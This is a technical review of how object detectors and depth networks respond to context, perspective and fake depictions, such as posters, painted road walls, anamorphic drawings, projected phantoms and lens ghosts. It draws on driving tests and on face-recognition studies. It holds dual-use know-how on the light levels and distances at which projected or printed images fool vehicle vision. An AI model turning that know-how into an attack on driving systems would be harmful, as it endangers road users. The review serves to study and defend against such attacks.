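Detectors performed best near the middle of the compatibility scale. If they simply used context as an expectation, their performance should have kept improving as the scene became more compatible with the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured the share of objects for which a detector produced any box with an overlap of at least 0.5, even if its confidence score was as low as 0.01. That share fell by 22.5 per cent in the least compatible fifth of scenes, 3.6 per cent in the middle fifth and 9.9 per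 cent in the most compatible fifth.

Detectors may learn rather specific combinations of object and scene, including the usual light, scale and arrangement, so an object pasted into a nearly familiar scene violates these patterns. Another possibility is that the fifths contain different mixes of objects, since only classes tied closely to one kind of place can reach the highest values. Those classes may be harder to detect for other reasons.

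Confidence scores hardly changed for the objects that the detectors still found. The average score dropped by 3.3 per cent in the least compatible fifth and changed by less than 1 per cent, up or down, in the others. So a detector that found a cow in an office gave it nearly the same score as in the field. Even in the least compatible scenes, the detectors kept more than three quarters of the boxes, whereas a plausibility check would have rejected many objects there and left the most compatible scenes unchanged.

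### Pasting and the control with unaltered photographs

As in the elephant experiment, some of the losses could come from visible edges where the objects were pasted in. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore compared five ways of inserting them, from raw pasting to strong smoothing of edges, brightness and fine detail. The size of the losses varied, but the curve along the compatibility scale kept its general shape.

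The results also roughly limit how much of the loss pasting itself could explain. If pasting reduced the number of boxes by the same amount in every scene, it could explain at most the 3.6 per cent lost in the middle fifth, not the 22.5 per cent lost in the least compatible fifth. This assumes that the cut is equally visible in every scene, which may be wrong when an object from a sunny field is pasted into a dark corridor. Cutting out each object and pasting it back into its own photograph would have been a cleaner control.

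For their other control, the team used a classifier to label the type of place in each unaltered COCO photograph. They gave all 36,335 pairs of object and scene a compatibility value and divided the pairs into fifths by that value. Performance was again best in the middle of the range. In the least compatible fifth, average precision was 23 to 35 per cent lower and misses were 29 to 66 per cent higher. In the most compatible fifth, average precision was 6 to 14 per cent lower and misses were 8 to 23 per cent higher.

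This shows that pasting does not fully explain the pattern, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the same object appears in many scenes in the pasted images, while each fifth of the unaltered photographs contains different objects. Books in a library, for example, may be hard to detect because they are small and packed together, rather than because they fit the scene too well.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained YOLO26M with about 11,000 altered images added to the usual 118,000. Average precision on unaltered photographs rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, depending on the alteration. They report that training on replaced backgrounds best prepared the detector for other alterations, with a gain of 11.3 points. However, they compare the retrained detector's average over four alterations with a baseline average over five, which includes replaced backgrounds, by far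 the hardest. When both averages cover the same four alterations, the gain is about 0.7 points.

How often training images show objects outside their usual scenes seems to matter. Saha and colleagues trained YOLOv2 on images that each had an object from another photograph pasted in, and its score on clean images fell from 76.9 to 65.7. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* also reports that pasting objects at random positions fails as a training method. Mixing a small share of such images with ordinary ones may still help. Either way, this kind of training rewards a detector for finding objects in the wrong scene, which helps it avoid misses but doesn't train it to reject implausible objects.

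### Wrong positions, sizes and angles

The other alterations in ContextShift changed one object and left the rest of the scene in place. ContextShift filled the gap where the object had been with matching background. These are the averages for the five detectors, counting only the altered object.

| Change to the object | Relative score | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 0.94 | +16% | −20% |
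| Enlarged | 1.05 | −9% | +5% |
| Shrunk | 0.81 | +106% | −18% |
| Rotated | 0.57 | +94% | +6% |

(The paper's summary prints the change in misses for moved objects with a minus sign, but its figures for the individual detectors average to an increase of 16 per cent.)

Moving an object by up to 40 per cent of the image's size reduced the detectors' performance only slightly. Some of these moves must have left objects hanging in the air, since the team moved them up as well as sideways and down. Others left the scene plausible, such as moving a bird across the sky, and the paper doesn't report the two kinds separately. The team also excluded images in which the moved object would have overlapped another. The small average loss shows that position matters somewhat, but it doesn't show exactly how often a detector misses a floating object.

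When ContextShift made objects too small, detectors did worse, but when it enlarged them, every detector did better. If detectors compared an object's size with its surroundings, making it too large should also have hurt them. The simplest explanation is that detectors do better when an object covers more pixels. For the people Biederman and colleagues tested, wrong size was the most damaging violation. The comparison is not exact, because ContextShift enlarged objects by at most 75 per cent, and a dog that much larger than another may still be a plausible size.

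Rotation reduced detection the most, but it is the weakest evidence about context because rotating an object changes its features as well as its relation to the scene. Detection was worst at quarter turns and 45 degrees and partly recovered at 180 degrees, where vertical edges are vertical again. Rotating the whole photograph by the same angle would have shown how much of the loss came from the mismatch with the scene.

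These results and the background tests support a limited form of the claim that detectors ignore context. The scene affects which objects a detector misses, but the detector seldom rejects an object for being in the wrong place or moderately the wrong size. The tests provide no evidence that it compares the object with the scene before reporting a box.

### Why a suitable scene protects a poster

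When a life-sized poster of a person stands at a bus stop, the surrounding scene either makes a detector more likely to accept the poster as a person or makes no difference. The pavement and bus shelter have features that usually surround real people, and any learned expectation that people appear at bus stops raises the score. Even a separate test of which objects appear together, and at what relative position and scale, like the one in *Connecting the Dots* (2020), would detect little wrong.

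With the invented numbers for the pavement, the scene contributes odds of 1 to 10 for both a real person standing at the bus stop and the poster, because their surroundings are the same. No value of these odds could distinguish the person from the poster. Only the appearance ratio can, and it will be nearly equal for both unless the network has learned to use the poster's frame, flatness or printed surface. Making detectors rely more on context would therefore not solve the problem, and might raise the poster's score.

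The speed limit projected onto a tree is a similar case, since real signs often stand in front of trees. A check could have found that the sign had no post, but the small drop in performance for moved objects suggests that ordinary detectors give little weight to such a fault. The Mobileye device displayed the limit, but this doesn't show how much context influenced it, if at all.

A person printed on a bus also appears in a setting where real people are common, since pedestrians stand beside buses and walk in front of them. In a single image, the printed figure covers part of the bus much as a real pedestrian would. Its feet may end slightly above the road, at the lower edge of the panel, which would break the relation of support. To use this clue, a detector would have to find the feet and the road and compare their positions. It could miss the gap and still score well on benchmarks, because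 parked cars often hide real pedestrians' feet.

A living room, by contrast, makes an elephant unlikely. That expectation might remove the box around a picture of an elephant on the wall, but it would count equally against a live elephant, as with the cow on the carpet.

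## Size, perspective and depth

A single photograph does not determine the size or distance of anything in it. The same pixels could come from a man standing in a field, a small figure hanging close to the lens or a painting on the ground. Knowing where the camera was and how large people usually are rules out most of these. A detection is geometrically consistent if one solid object of the named class, at a normal size and in a single place, could have produced the image or series of images. A test for this uses the detector's box to calculate how tall the object would have to be, or how far it stands in front of its background, then checks whether a real object of that class could have that height or distance.

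### Height from the horizon

Hoiem, Efros and Hebert (2008), in *Putting Objects in Perspective*, derived a simple formula for the height of an object that stands on flat ground in front of a level camera. Any point as high as the camera appears on the horizon row, however far away it is. At the object's distance, the rows between its feet and the horizon therefore span exactly the camera's height, and the object's own height follows by proportion. If rows count downward from the top of the image,

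height = camera height × (foot row − top row) / (foot row − horizon row)

Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the horizon is at row 500. A figure from row 480 to row 600 is 1.5 × 120/100 = 1.8 m tall, which is normal for an adult. A figure from row 400 to row 520 also covers 120 rows, but it would be 1.5 × 120/20 = 9 m tall, so it can't be a person standing on the road.

Hoiem and colleagues used the formula to adjust a detector's scores, not as a strict test. If adults average 1.7 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m (invented numbers), a person with feet at row 600 should cover about 113 rows, give or take 7, and one with feet at row 520 about 23, give or take 1. Their program combined this expectation with the detector's output and a rough map of ground, upright surfaces and sky. Because the photographs came from unknown cameras, the program also had to estimate the horizon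 and the camera's height, partly from the detected objects. In one example scene, the method doubled the rate of correct detections at about the same rate of false positives.

The formula is least reliable when the object isn't resting on the ground, and it is also less accurate if the camera tilts steeply or has a wide-angle lens. For a car, slopes cause the first problem. If a pedestrian's feet are *r* metres above the level of the road under the car, the calculated height is the true height times 1.5/(1.5 − *r*). On a road that climbs at 2 per cent, an adult 40 m ahead stands 0.8 m higher than the car, and the formula gives a height of 3.9 m. For an adult on a bank 1.2 m high it gives 9 m, the same as the impossible figure in the example, so a strict test would discard a correct detection of a real person.

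Braking has a similar effect, because the front of the car dips. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a dip of one degree moves the horizon by about 17 rows. If the program still assumes the horizon is at row 500, it estimates that an adult 40 m away on a flat road is 3.4 m tall. The formula doesn't work for most traffic signs, because the detector draws its box around the plate, not the foot of the post.

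A life-size print of a person at road level passes the height test because its feet and head fall on the same image rows as a real person's. If a 1.8 m figure is printed on the side of a bus with its feet 30 cm above the road, a camera at 1.5 m gives an estimated height of 2.25 m at any distance. A limit loose enough to allow for gentle slopes would accept it. A picture lying on a level road is easier to reject, because all of it is below the horizon and its estimated height is always less than the camera's. With the same camera, it would be too short for most adults but could pass for a child.

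### Depth from a moving camera

When a camera moves, nearby points shift further across the image than distant ones. This effect, called parallax, reveals depth without any assumption about the object's size or where its feet are. A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *f* × *X*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The table shows how three points, each 2 m to the side, move in the image when a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves forward by 1 m.

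| Point | Before (pixels from centre) | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of a person, 20 m ahead | 100.0 | 105.3 | 5.26 |
| Back of the same person, 20.3 m ahead | 98.5 | 103.6 | 5.10 |
| Background, 30 m ahead | 66.7 | 69.0 | 2.30 |

At this range, the front and back of the person separate by only about 0.16 pixel, which image noise would easily hide, but the person and the background visibly separate by about 3 pixels. A figure on a poster has no gap behind it, so it moves together with its printed background. GhostBusters, the plausibility check from Ben-Gurion University, includes a component that analyzes this kind of movement.

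A program would look for the separation at the person's outline, where it is smaller. The background visible right beside the outline is 3 m to the side, not 2 m, and separates from the person by 1.8 pixels. A pedestrian standing 1 m in front of a parked bus separates from it by at most half a pixel, so the test is weakest at distinguishing a real person near a bus from one printed on it. If the bus is moving, the program also has to subtract the bus's motion.

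Parallax is also weak straight ahead, where a pedestrian is in most danger. The edge of that person's body is perhaps 25 cm from the centre line, and it separates from the background by only about 0.2 pixel after the car advances 1 m. After 10 m the separation is about 6 pixels, but the car has then covered half the distance to the person. A second camera provides parallax before the car moves. Between the images from two cameras 30 cm apart, the person at 20 m is offset by 15 pixels and the background at 30 m by 10, even if the person is directly in front.

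Neither method can reject a life-size cardboard figure standing alone on the pavement, because it has the right height and a real gap behind it. Its flatness would show close up, but at 20 m a test would need to measure a difference of a fraction of a pixel.

### What a standard detector leaves out

A standard detector processes each image separately, with no input for the camera's height, the horizon or the focal length. It doesn't calculate heights or distances in metres at any step.

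Hoiem and colleagues noted in 2008 that most detectors treated all sizes and positions as equally likely. Convolutional networks kept much of this assumption. They use the same weights and anchors everywhere in the image, so a person 120 pixels tall produces much the same features whether their feet are at row 520 or row 600.

A network could still learn that the feet of people further away appear higher in the image. But photographs in general collections such as COCO come from cameras at many different heights and angles, and training programs often crop and rescale them. The same row of pixels may then correspond to a distance of 5 m in one image and 50 m in another, so it is unsurprising that detectors did better on the enlarged objects in ContextShift.

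Many driving systems add distance information in other ways. A three-dimensional detector, for example, gives each object a box measured in metres instead of pixels. If it uses a single image from one camera at a time, it must infer distance from the contents of that image.

### How one network judged distance

There are two obvious ways to estimate the distance of an object on the road from a single image. One uses its apparent size and the other uses its position:

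distance from size = focal length × true height / height in pixels

distance from position = focal length × camera height / (foot row − horizon row)

If the figure between rows 400 and 520 is a 1.8 m adult, its size implies a distance of 15 m, but its position in the image implies 75 m. This is the same inconsistency found with the height formula. A network that used both cues could in principle detect it.

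van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which cue one such network used. MonoDepth estimates a depth for every pixel, and its developers trained it on KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car. The researchers cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into others at simulated distances of up to three times the original. In one set of images both size and position changed with distance, as they normally would. In the other two sets, only one of them changed.

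MonoDepth estimated the distance correctly when an object's position and size in the image both changed. When only the position changed, it slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. When only the size changed, its estimate stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size with its wheels on the same image row.

Position is a useful cue only if the network can accurately estimate where the horizon is. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth only partly corrected for changes in the camera's angle. In unaltered KITTI images, its estimated horizon moved by about 0.60 rows for each row that the true horizon moved. When they simulated larger changes by cropping the images at different heights, it moved by 0.71 rows. The estimated distances of obstacles also changed with the angle, the same weakness that makes the height formula fail when a car brakes.

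MonoDepth also needed a visible edge where an object met the road. A refrigerator and a dog pasted into street images did not reliably appear in its depth map, which showed flat road when they were missing. Adding a dark shadow underneath made both appear, though the refrigerator appeared only up to the gap between its two doors. A plain black triangle appeared without an added shadow. For a car, the bottom and side edges were enough for an almost complete obstacle to appear, even with the middle missing. Colour hardly mattered, as the average relative error rose only from 0.124 to 0.130 on grey images.

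These results suggest that a similar network could mistake a print with a strong lower edge for a solid obstacle, though van Dijk and de Croon did not test any prints. They studied one network trained on one dataset and warned that others might behave differently. Newer networks may well use more cues. *DepthCues* (2024), a test for large image models, covers six that people use: height in the image, light and shadow, objects hiding one another, perspective, size, and the way texture becomes finer with distance. Using all six would make a network better at judging real scenes, but a good photograph of a street also reproduces all six.

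### Depth estimates for flat pictures

A depth network should assign a picture on a wall the same depth as the wall. If it has learned to estimate depth from perspective and shadows, it may instead estimate the depth of the scene in the picture.

*The 3D Mirage* (2025) assembled 468 photographs to measure this error, including chalk drawings on pavements, murals and large advertisements. About 80 per cent of the scenes are outdoors, 40 per cent are on pedestrian walkways, and only 8 per cent resemble billboards. The researchers outlined each illusion by hand and excluded any real objects on top of it. The exclusion matters because about 40 per cent of the scenes contain real people or objects on or near the picture, and a method that flattened the whole area would erase them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the collection can't show how often depth networks make this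 mistake on an ordinary street.

A second camera should help, because the offset between two images of a flat wall comes from the wall and not from the scene painted on it. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) combines two-camera matching with a single-image depth network, and must handle cases where the two disagree. Its test set, MonoTrap, has 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like transparent surfaces. Lidar provides the true distances. These scenes readily fool methods that use one image.

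However, two cameras do not fully solve the problem in practice. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested current methods on a much larger collection of nearly 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images. Illusions fooled methods that used one image, two cameras or several views. The geometry of two cameras is still sound, but the program must first match points between the two images. Modern programs learn to do this from examples, and where a surface offers little to match, they can rely on what similar scenes usually look like.

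Yao and colleagues added a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, to help choose between the single-image and two-camera estimates. They report better results than earlier methods. This approach depends on the model recognising a picture as a picture, so the problem of distinguishing a depiction from the real thing remains, but a different network has to solve it.

### The painted wall

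The best-known road test of apparent depth used an image to hide a real obstacle, whereas phantoms usually suggest one that isn't there. In a video from March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, put a wall across a road and covered it with an image of the road ahead. The relevant error was therefore a false negative, a failure to detect the wall.

Gizmodo reported that a Tesla Model Y drove through the wall at about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). A car with lidar took the same series of tests. The wall was polystyrene foam and nobody was hurt. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, therefore classes the event as a hazard, not an incident.

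Viewers soon disputed whether Autopilot had been on. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* concludes from the video that Rober had switched it on and that it switched itself off a fraction of a second before the impact. Neither Autopilot nor the car's automatic emergency braking stopped the car. Rober released unedited footage and wrote that Autopilot disengaged 17 frames before the wall. But his feet were on neither pedal, according to his post in Futurism.

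If the video ran at 30 frames a second, 17 frames last just under 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 40 miles per hour travels about 10 m. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 20 m of hard braking, so the car could not have stopped even if it had detected the wall at that moment. Electrek compares this with crashes with emergency vehicles investigated by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, in which Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact on average. Autopilot was in control during the approach, so the failure to detect the wall was still Autopilot's, despite the late disengagement.

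Other objections are stronger. Rober used Autopilot, not Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced software, which also needs a driver to supervise it. The video also seemed to combine several takes. Luminar, which supplied the lidar car, sells lidar and so had an interest in the result. EarlyGame reports that Luminar showed the video on its website and later removed it as criticism grew.

Later that month, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, answered the objection about software by repeating the test with FSD switched on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a wall supported by a truck on a closed course. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports that the wall showed a printed continuation of the road and that Paul braked manually to avoid wrecking the car.

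| Car | Computer and software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Y (Rober) | Autopilot | Drove through the wall |
| 2022 Model Y (Paul) | Hardware 3, FSD 12.5.4.2 | Driver had to brake in every run |
| 2025 Cybertruck (Paul) | Hardware 4, FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped by itself in every run |

The Cybertruck displayed the obstacle early and came to a full stop. Dnistran credits the newer cameras, which record more detail, and software that can process video at full resolution. The comparison can't separate the effects of the cameras, the software and the different vehicle. The light had also changed. MotorBiscuit points out that the Cybertruck's runs were in the evening, while the wall's colours were closer to daylight. A wall that is brighter or bluer than its surroundings is easier to detect, so the Cybertruck might have reacted to a visible edge rather than to depth. Running both cars at the same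 hour would have removed this doubt.

The Cybertruck test shows that a Tesla can stop for a wall printed with a road using cameras alone. The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall, and a spot on the printed road looks 100 m away and appears 100 pixels from the image centre. At 40 miles per hour, the car moves forward 5 m in just over a quarter of a second. Over that distance, the printed spot shifts by about 14 pixels, while a real spot 100 m away would shift by about 5. Software that compared successive images could detect this difference in time to brake, but Tesla hasn't published what its software did in either test.

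In one of the Model Y's runs, the dashboard showed a barrier only when the car had nearly reached it. The older system could apparently detect the wall, but did so too late.

### The same trick in simulation

Finding out how often driving models would fail, and why, requires more than a few runs on video. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark for models that drive a simulated car, and its obstacles include a wall across the road. The simulator, CARLA, generates the camera images and sensor readings and moves the car according to the model's commands. Each difficult route is paired with one at the same place without the unusual element, so any drop in performance comes from that element.

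In four of the five wall cases, the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. Four models had driven well on ordinary routes, but their combined scores for safe driving and route completion all fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo, a model with one front camera, adjusted its planned path to the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it.

The picture on the wall explains only part of this. In one illustrated case, SimLingo reacted to the wall by trying to change lanes, but hit it because it blocked the other lanes too. PlanT 2.0 also scored 0, although it has no camera and receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so the picture could not have misled it. TransFuser++ failed despite having lidar. Because the models scored 0, they must also have failed in the one case without a printed road.

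Tests in which trucks, vans or hay bales closed the road completely suggest the same weakness as the other blocked roads. PlanT 2.0's score dropped by 69.5 per cent and TransFuser++'s by 26.7 per cent. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned CARLA's familiar situations instead of a general idea of free and occupied space, though they do not claim that the results carry over directly to real cars. The main lesson for pictures is that measuring depth doesn't help unless the system has learned to stop for whatever it measures.

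*Fail2Drive* also can't show whether a three-dimensional detector, which works in metres, would place a person printed on a bus in the plane of the bus or in front of it. A car must stop for a wall whatever is pictured on it, but it should not stop for a figure on a bus in the next lane.

### Pictures that look solid from one place

The vehicle pictures in *PHANTOM* are anamorphic, which means they look right from only one position, like pavement drawings that seem to show a hole. The tests with approaching cars took place entirely in the CARLA driving simulator.

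Four detectors processed the images from the simulated car's camera. The illusion began to work only within about 10 m. In clear weather, every image taken from about 7 to 8 m away fooled Faster R-CNN. Rain and darkness weakened the effect but did not remove it. RetinaNet accepted the pictures over a much narrower range than the other detectors, although it was the least accurate of the four to begin with.

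The researchers emphasise how little time remains at such distances. At 30 to 40 miles per hour, a car covers 8 m in about half a second. They infer that the car would have to brake hard and that the vehicle behind might hit it, but their detector tests measured rates of false detection, not braking.

A system could also use the short range as a clue. A real stationary vehicle on an open road would have been visible for seconds, growing steadily, before the car came within 10 m, whereas this one appears at close range where earlier images showed only a mark on the asphalt. *PHANTOM* attributes the success at low speed to the illusion building up in the detector's "temporal buffer". This is odd, because the standard versions of the four detectors have no such buffer. They process each image separately, so they accepted the picture at 8 m without comparing it with the image from 20 m.

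## Transparent and projected images: faint objects made of light

The pedestrian that the Model X braked for was a picture made of light, and the road stayed visible through it. A reflection in a shop window is see-through in much the same way. A detector can accept a person with asphalt showing through their chest because adding light to a scene leaves most of the picture's edges in the camera image.

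### Why projected fakes belong to the night

A surface that doesn't glow sends back a fixed share of the light that reaches it, called its reflectance. A projector only adds to that light:

recorded brightness = reflectance × (ambient light + projected light)

Suppose a projector adds 100 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) to the white parts of a picture and nothing to the black parts. In 10 lux of ambient light, the white parts receive 110 lux and the black parts 10, so the contrast is 11 to 1. In 10,000 lux, they receive 10,100 and 10,000, a contrast of 1.01 to 1. If the camera records the black parts at 128 on its scale from 0 to 255, it records the white parts at about 129, and image noise easily hides the difference.

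| Ambient light | Contrast with 100 lux of projected light | Projector's share of the light on white parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux, street lamps at night | 11 to 1 | 91% |
| 40 lux, sunset under cloud | 3.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 400 lux, clear sunset | 1.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 10,000 lux, daylight | 1.01 to 1 | 1% |

The formula also shows why projectors cannot produce black. They can only add light, so the black parts of an image, such as a projected pedestrian's shoes, look like ordinary road.

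The contrast is the same on asphalt as on a white screen because reflectance cancels out. Reflectance still matters in practice, because a dark surface returns little light and the camera's noise hides more of the picture. Ben Nassi said in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* that his group brightened the projected pedestrian because a real road reflects light poorly. Reflectance also varies with colour. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected many colours onto a real stop sign and found that its red areas returned mostly shades of red, whatever colour they projected.

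They aimed to hide the sign with an optimised pattern. In 120 lux of ambient light, three of four networks missed the sign in more than 99 per cent of frames, while Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, was less affected at short range. The effect was weaker at 300 lux and weaker still at 600. Their projector put about 800 lux of white light on the sign, so the formula gives an available contrast of 7.7 to 1 at 120 lux and 2.3 to 1 at 600 lux. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports that the effect weakens rapidly in brighter light, and puts the workable range below 400 lux.

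These limits may not apply to fake objects, because a picture projected on a blank wall doesn't have to overpower a sign's red and white, as a pattern meant to hide a stop sign does. But in the Mobileye tests, which are closer to the case of a fake because Nassi and colleagues projected whole signs, the device was also most reliable in the evening and at night.

### A blend of picture and background

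Image editors describe a half-transparent picture with a simple formula. If *F* is the brightness of the picture at some pixel, *B* that of the background and α the picture's opacity, from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid, the result is

α*F* + (1 − α)*B*

Two neighbouring parts of the picture with brightness *F*₁ and *F*₂ then differ by α(*F*₁ − *F*₂) on an even background. The outline also remains, but fainter, because the blend differs from the bare background by α(*F* − *B*). *Opacity Is Not Just Opacity* (2026) describes the equation as scaling the colour difference between object and background. Edges in the background show through at 1 − α times their strength.

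A figure with a pale jacket of brightness 200 and dark trousers of brightness 40 stands in front of a wall whose bricks and mortar differ by 40. At an opacity of 0.5, the edge between jacket and trousers has a step of 80 and the brickwork a step of 20. At 0.2, both have a step of 32, so the figure's edges are all still there but the wall's are just as strong.

A projection on a plain surface is a special case. When the camera sets its exposure so that the brightest part is white, the image is the original picture blended with white, and α is the projector's share of the light, as given in the table. As daylight increases, the picture fades toward white.

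Light projected onto a textured surface multiplies the texture instead of mixing with it. White road paint might reflect five times as much light as the asphalt beside it, and that ratio stays the same even under the brightest part of the projection.

### Whether faint features still match

The first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums of pixel values, so its sums for a blend are exactly α times those for the picture plus 1 − α times those for the background. A blank wall adds nothing to the sums of units that respond to edges, so a faint figure on the wall produces the same pattern of responses in those units as a solid one, only weaker.

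Later layers would pass this weaker pattern on unchanged if they only multiplied their inputs by weights, summed the results and set negative values to zero. But most units also add a constant, called a bias, and a negative bias works as a threshold. With a bias of −0.3, a response of 1 becomes 0.7. At an opacity of 0.2, the same response shrinks to 0.2, and the bias pushes it below zero, so it disappears. As a picture fades, its weakest features should therefore disappear first.

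Contrast normalisation can undo some of this weakening. Many transformers divide each set of responses by its own spread, which cancels any weakening that is uniform across the set. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional detectors, normally uses averages fixed during training, so it doesn't adjust to one faint image. Neither method separates the figure from the wall, because normalisation strengthens the bricks along with the jacket.

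The camera's processing may also help. Braun and colleagues recorded European streets with a camera that distinguished far more brightness levels than an ordinary image file holds, then compressed them with a logarithmic curve. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a projection with a contrast of 11 to 1 would produce roughly the same difference in pixel values on dark asphalt as on pale concrete.

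Training on varied lighting clearly improves the detection of real people at night. Braun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on similar numbers of day images, night images or a mixture. The miss rate on night images, averaged over several levels of false alarms, was 33.4 per cent after training on day images alone, 23.1 after mixed training and 18.6 after night images alone. Mixed training barely changed the miss rate on day images, which went from 14.5 to 14.6 per cent. Night images have low contrast, little colour and more blur, so a detector trained on them has learned to accept weaker evidence of a person. It would probably accept a fainter projection too, but the experiment didn't include any projections.

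The most direct test would be to show an object detector the same picture at every opacity from 0 to 1 and record its score, but no such measurement has come to light. The nearest evidence is in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), which measured each pedestrian's contrast as the difference between the brightest and darkest parts of the image patch. True and false detections overlapped about equally at all levels of contrast, and the paper calls contrast an uninformative measure. Small size did far more harm. But the detector predates the networks now in use, and the pedestrians were solid. A solid person dressed in grey on a grey day can have low contrast without any background showing through.

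### Reflections in shop windows

Shop windows on ordinary streets often show see-through reflections of people. A pane of glass facing the camera reflects about 8 per cent of the light from the street and lets through most of the light from behind it. If a passer-by is 20 times as bright as the shop's interior, the reflection supplies about 63 per cent of the light at that spot. If the interior is as bright as the passer-by, the reflection supplies only 8 per cent. The same reflection can therefore look almost solid when the shop is dark.

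Braun and colleagues' annotators put depictions and reflections in a separate class from the ignore regions, so a box drawn on one could count as an error. Along with clothes, depictions and reflections were a main source of false positives for the best detector. Their share of the errors grew as the score threshold rose, which means that the detector gave many posters and reflections high scores. The results count depictions and reflections together, so they don't show how much of the problem is due to transparency.

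Training images probably teach detectors to tolerate this blending. The same dataset contains real people behind glass, often with the street reflected over them. A shopper behind a reflected street and a reflected shopper in front of a real shop are both blends of two scenes, and the blending formula does not show which layer contains the person. Braun and colleagues tagged people behind glass separately and excluded them from the scores.

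Lovisotto and colleagues mention that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from only its faded reflection in a window, but they don't say how often this happened.

### Ghosts inside the lens

Light also bounces between the glass elements of a camera lens, so a strong lamp can leave pale, see-through polygons, known as ghosts, in the image. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) showed that a projector could form a picture inside such a ghost. In the paper's example, the detector YOLOv3 detected a stop sign that existed only in the camera's image.

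Their success rates come from a classifier that named cropped images of signs, so they don't measure how often a detector would draw a box. With ordinary pictures of signs, the classifier accepted the ghost as the intended sign in 41 per cent of trials at 1 metre and 10 per cent at 5 metres. When the researchers added the same coarse pictures digitally, the rates were 98 and 14 per cent. At 1 metre, most of the failures therefore came from distortion of colour and brightness as the light passed through the lens. At 5 metres, the picture had shrunk to a grid of two by two blocks, which left little to distort.

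Outdoors, the researchers used optimised patterns of light to change how the classifier named real signs. The attack never worked at noon (40,000 lux), but it worked in 51 per cent of trials at dusk (4,000 lux) and 42.9 per cent at night (30 lux). It worked in much brighter surroundings than the projections that faded at 600 lux, partly because the light went straight into the lens instead of reflecting off a sign. The camera's automatic exposure also helped, since it darkens the whole scene in response to strong light, and the ghost image lost less brightness than the real sign. The paper doesn't explain why the attack did slightly worse at night than at dusk, but the car's headlights, which were on at night, may have brightened the real sign.

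### Pepper's ghost and face recognition

A free-space image appears to float in the air with no screen or wall at its position. The classic example is Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage effect in which a slanted sheet of glass reflects a brightly lit figure hidden from the audience. *Ghost Attack* used this effect against face recognition. It tested whether a program accepts one person as another, not whether an object detector detects a person at all.

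The researchers photographed faces on a laptop through a sheet of glass that reflected a second face from a tablet. They estimated that the glass reflected about 9 per cent, which gives

captured image = 0.91 × laptop face + 0.09 × reflected face

The tablet was 1 to 10 times as bright as the laptop, so the ghost supplied 9 to about 50 per cent of the light. A surface with low reflectance can still produce a bright image if the source is bright enough.

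The test covered 100 people and 8,482 frames. At a threshold that wrongly matches 5 per cent of pairs of different people, five face matchers accepted between 0.55 and 32.75 per cent of the frames as somebody else. ArcFace had the highest rate, but it matched only 6.73 per cent of the frames to the reflected face and 25.34 per cent to a third person who was in neither picture. At a stricter threshold of 1 per cent, it matched none of the frames to the reflected face. Blending two faces evidently made the matcher less likely to identify the original person, but seldom made it identify the intended one.

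The results for liveness tests are harder to interpret because the tests accepted most frames even without a ghost. Those frames showed a face on a laptop screen, which a liveness test should reject, yet three tests accepted between 89.75 and 95 per cent of them as live. With the ghost at full strength, the three accepted between 79.5 and 94.5 per cent, and two of them were somewhat more likely to reject a frame than before. Four programs that look for digitally blended faces did better. At a setting that wrongly flags 3 per cent of genuine faces, the best missed 16 per cent of the ghost frames and the worst missed 61 per cent. Transparency therefore left detectable traces in the image, at least for software trained to look for blends.

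### How a see-through object gives itself away

A figure made of added light can't be darker than the surface behind it. Real pedestrians usually have something dark on them, such as hair, trousers or the soles of their shoes, so a box in which every part is at least as bright as the road around it is suspicious. But a person in pale clothes on wet asphalt, lit by headlights, may look much the same. With lidar, a false object can instead appear dimmer than its background. *MirrorGuard* (2026) found that phantoms reflected in a mirror returned only 0.14 to 0.17 times as much light as the background at the same range.

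Background texture inside the outline is better evidence that a figure is made of light. Real legs would hide a lane marking behind them, whereas a projection leaves the marking visible at its full contrast with the road. Finer texture is less reliable. At 40 metres, one pixel of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels covers about 4 centimetres, so the grain of the asphalt blurs into an even grey. Extra lines inside the outline are also weak grounds for a detector to reject a figure, since real people stand behind railings and wire fences.

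A projected person casts no shadow, but the missing shadow is least useful for identifying projections at night, when they look most solid. Headlights sit close to the camera's line of sight, so a real pedestrian's shadow falls mostly behind the pedestrian, out of the camera's view.

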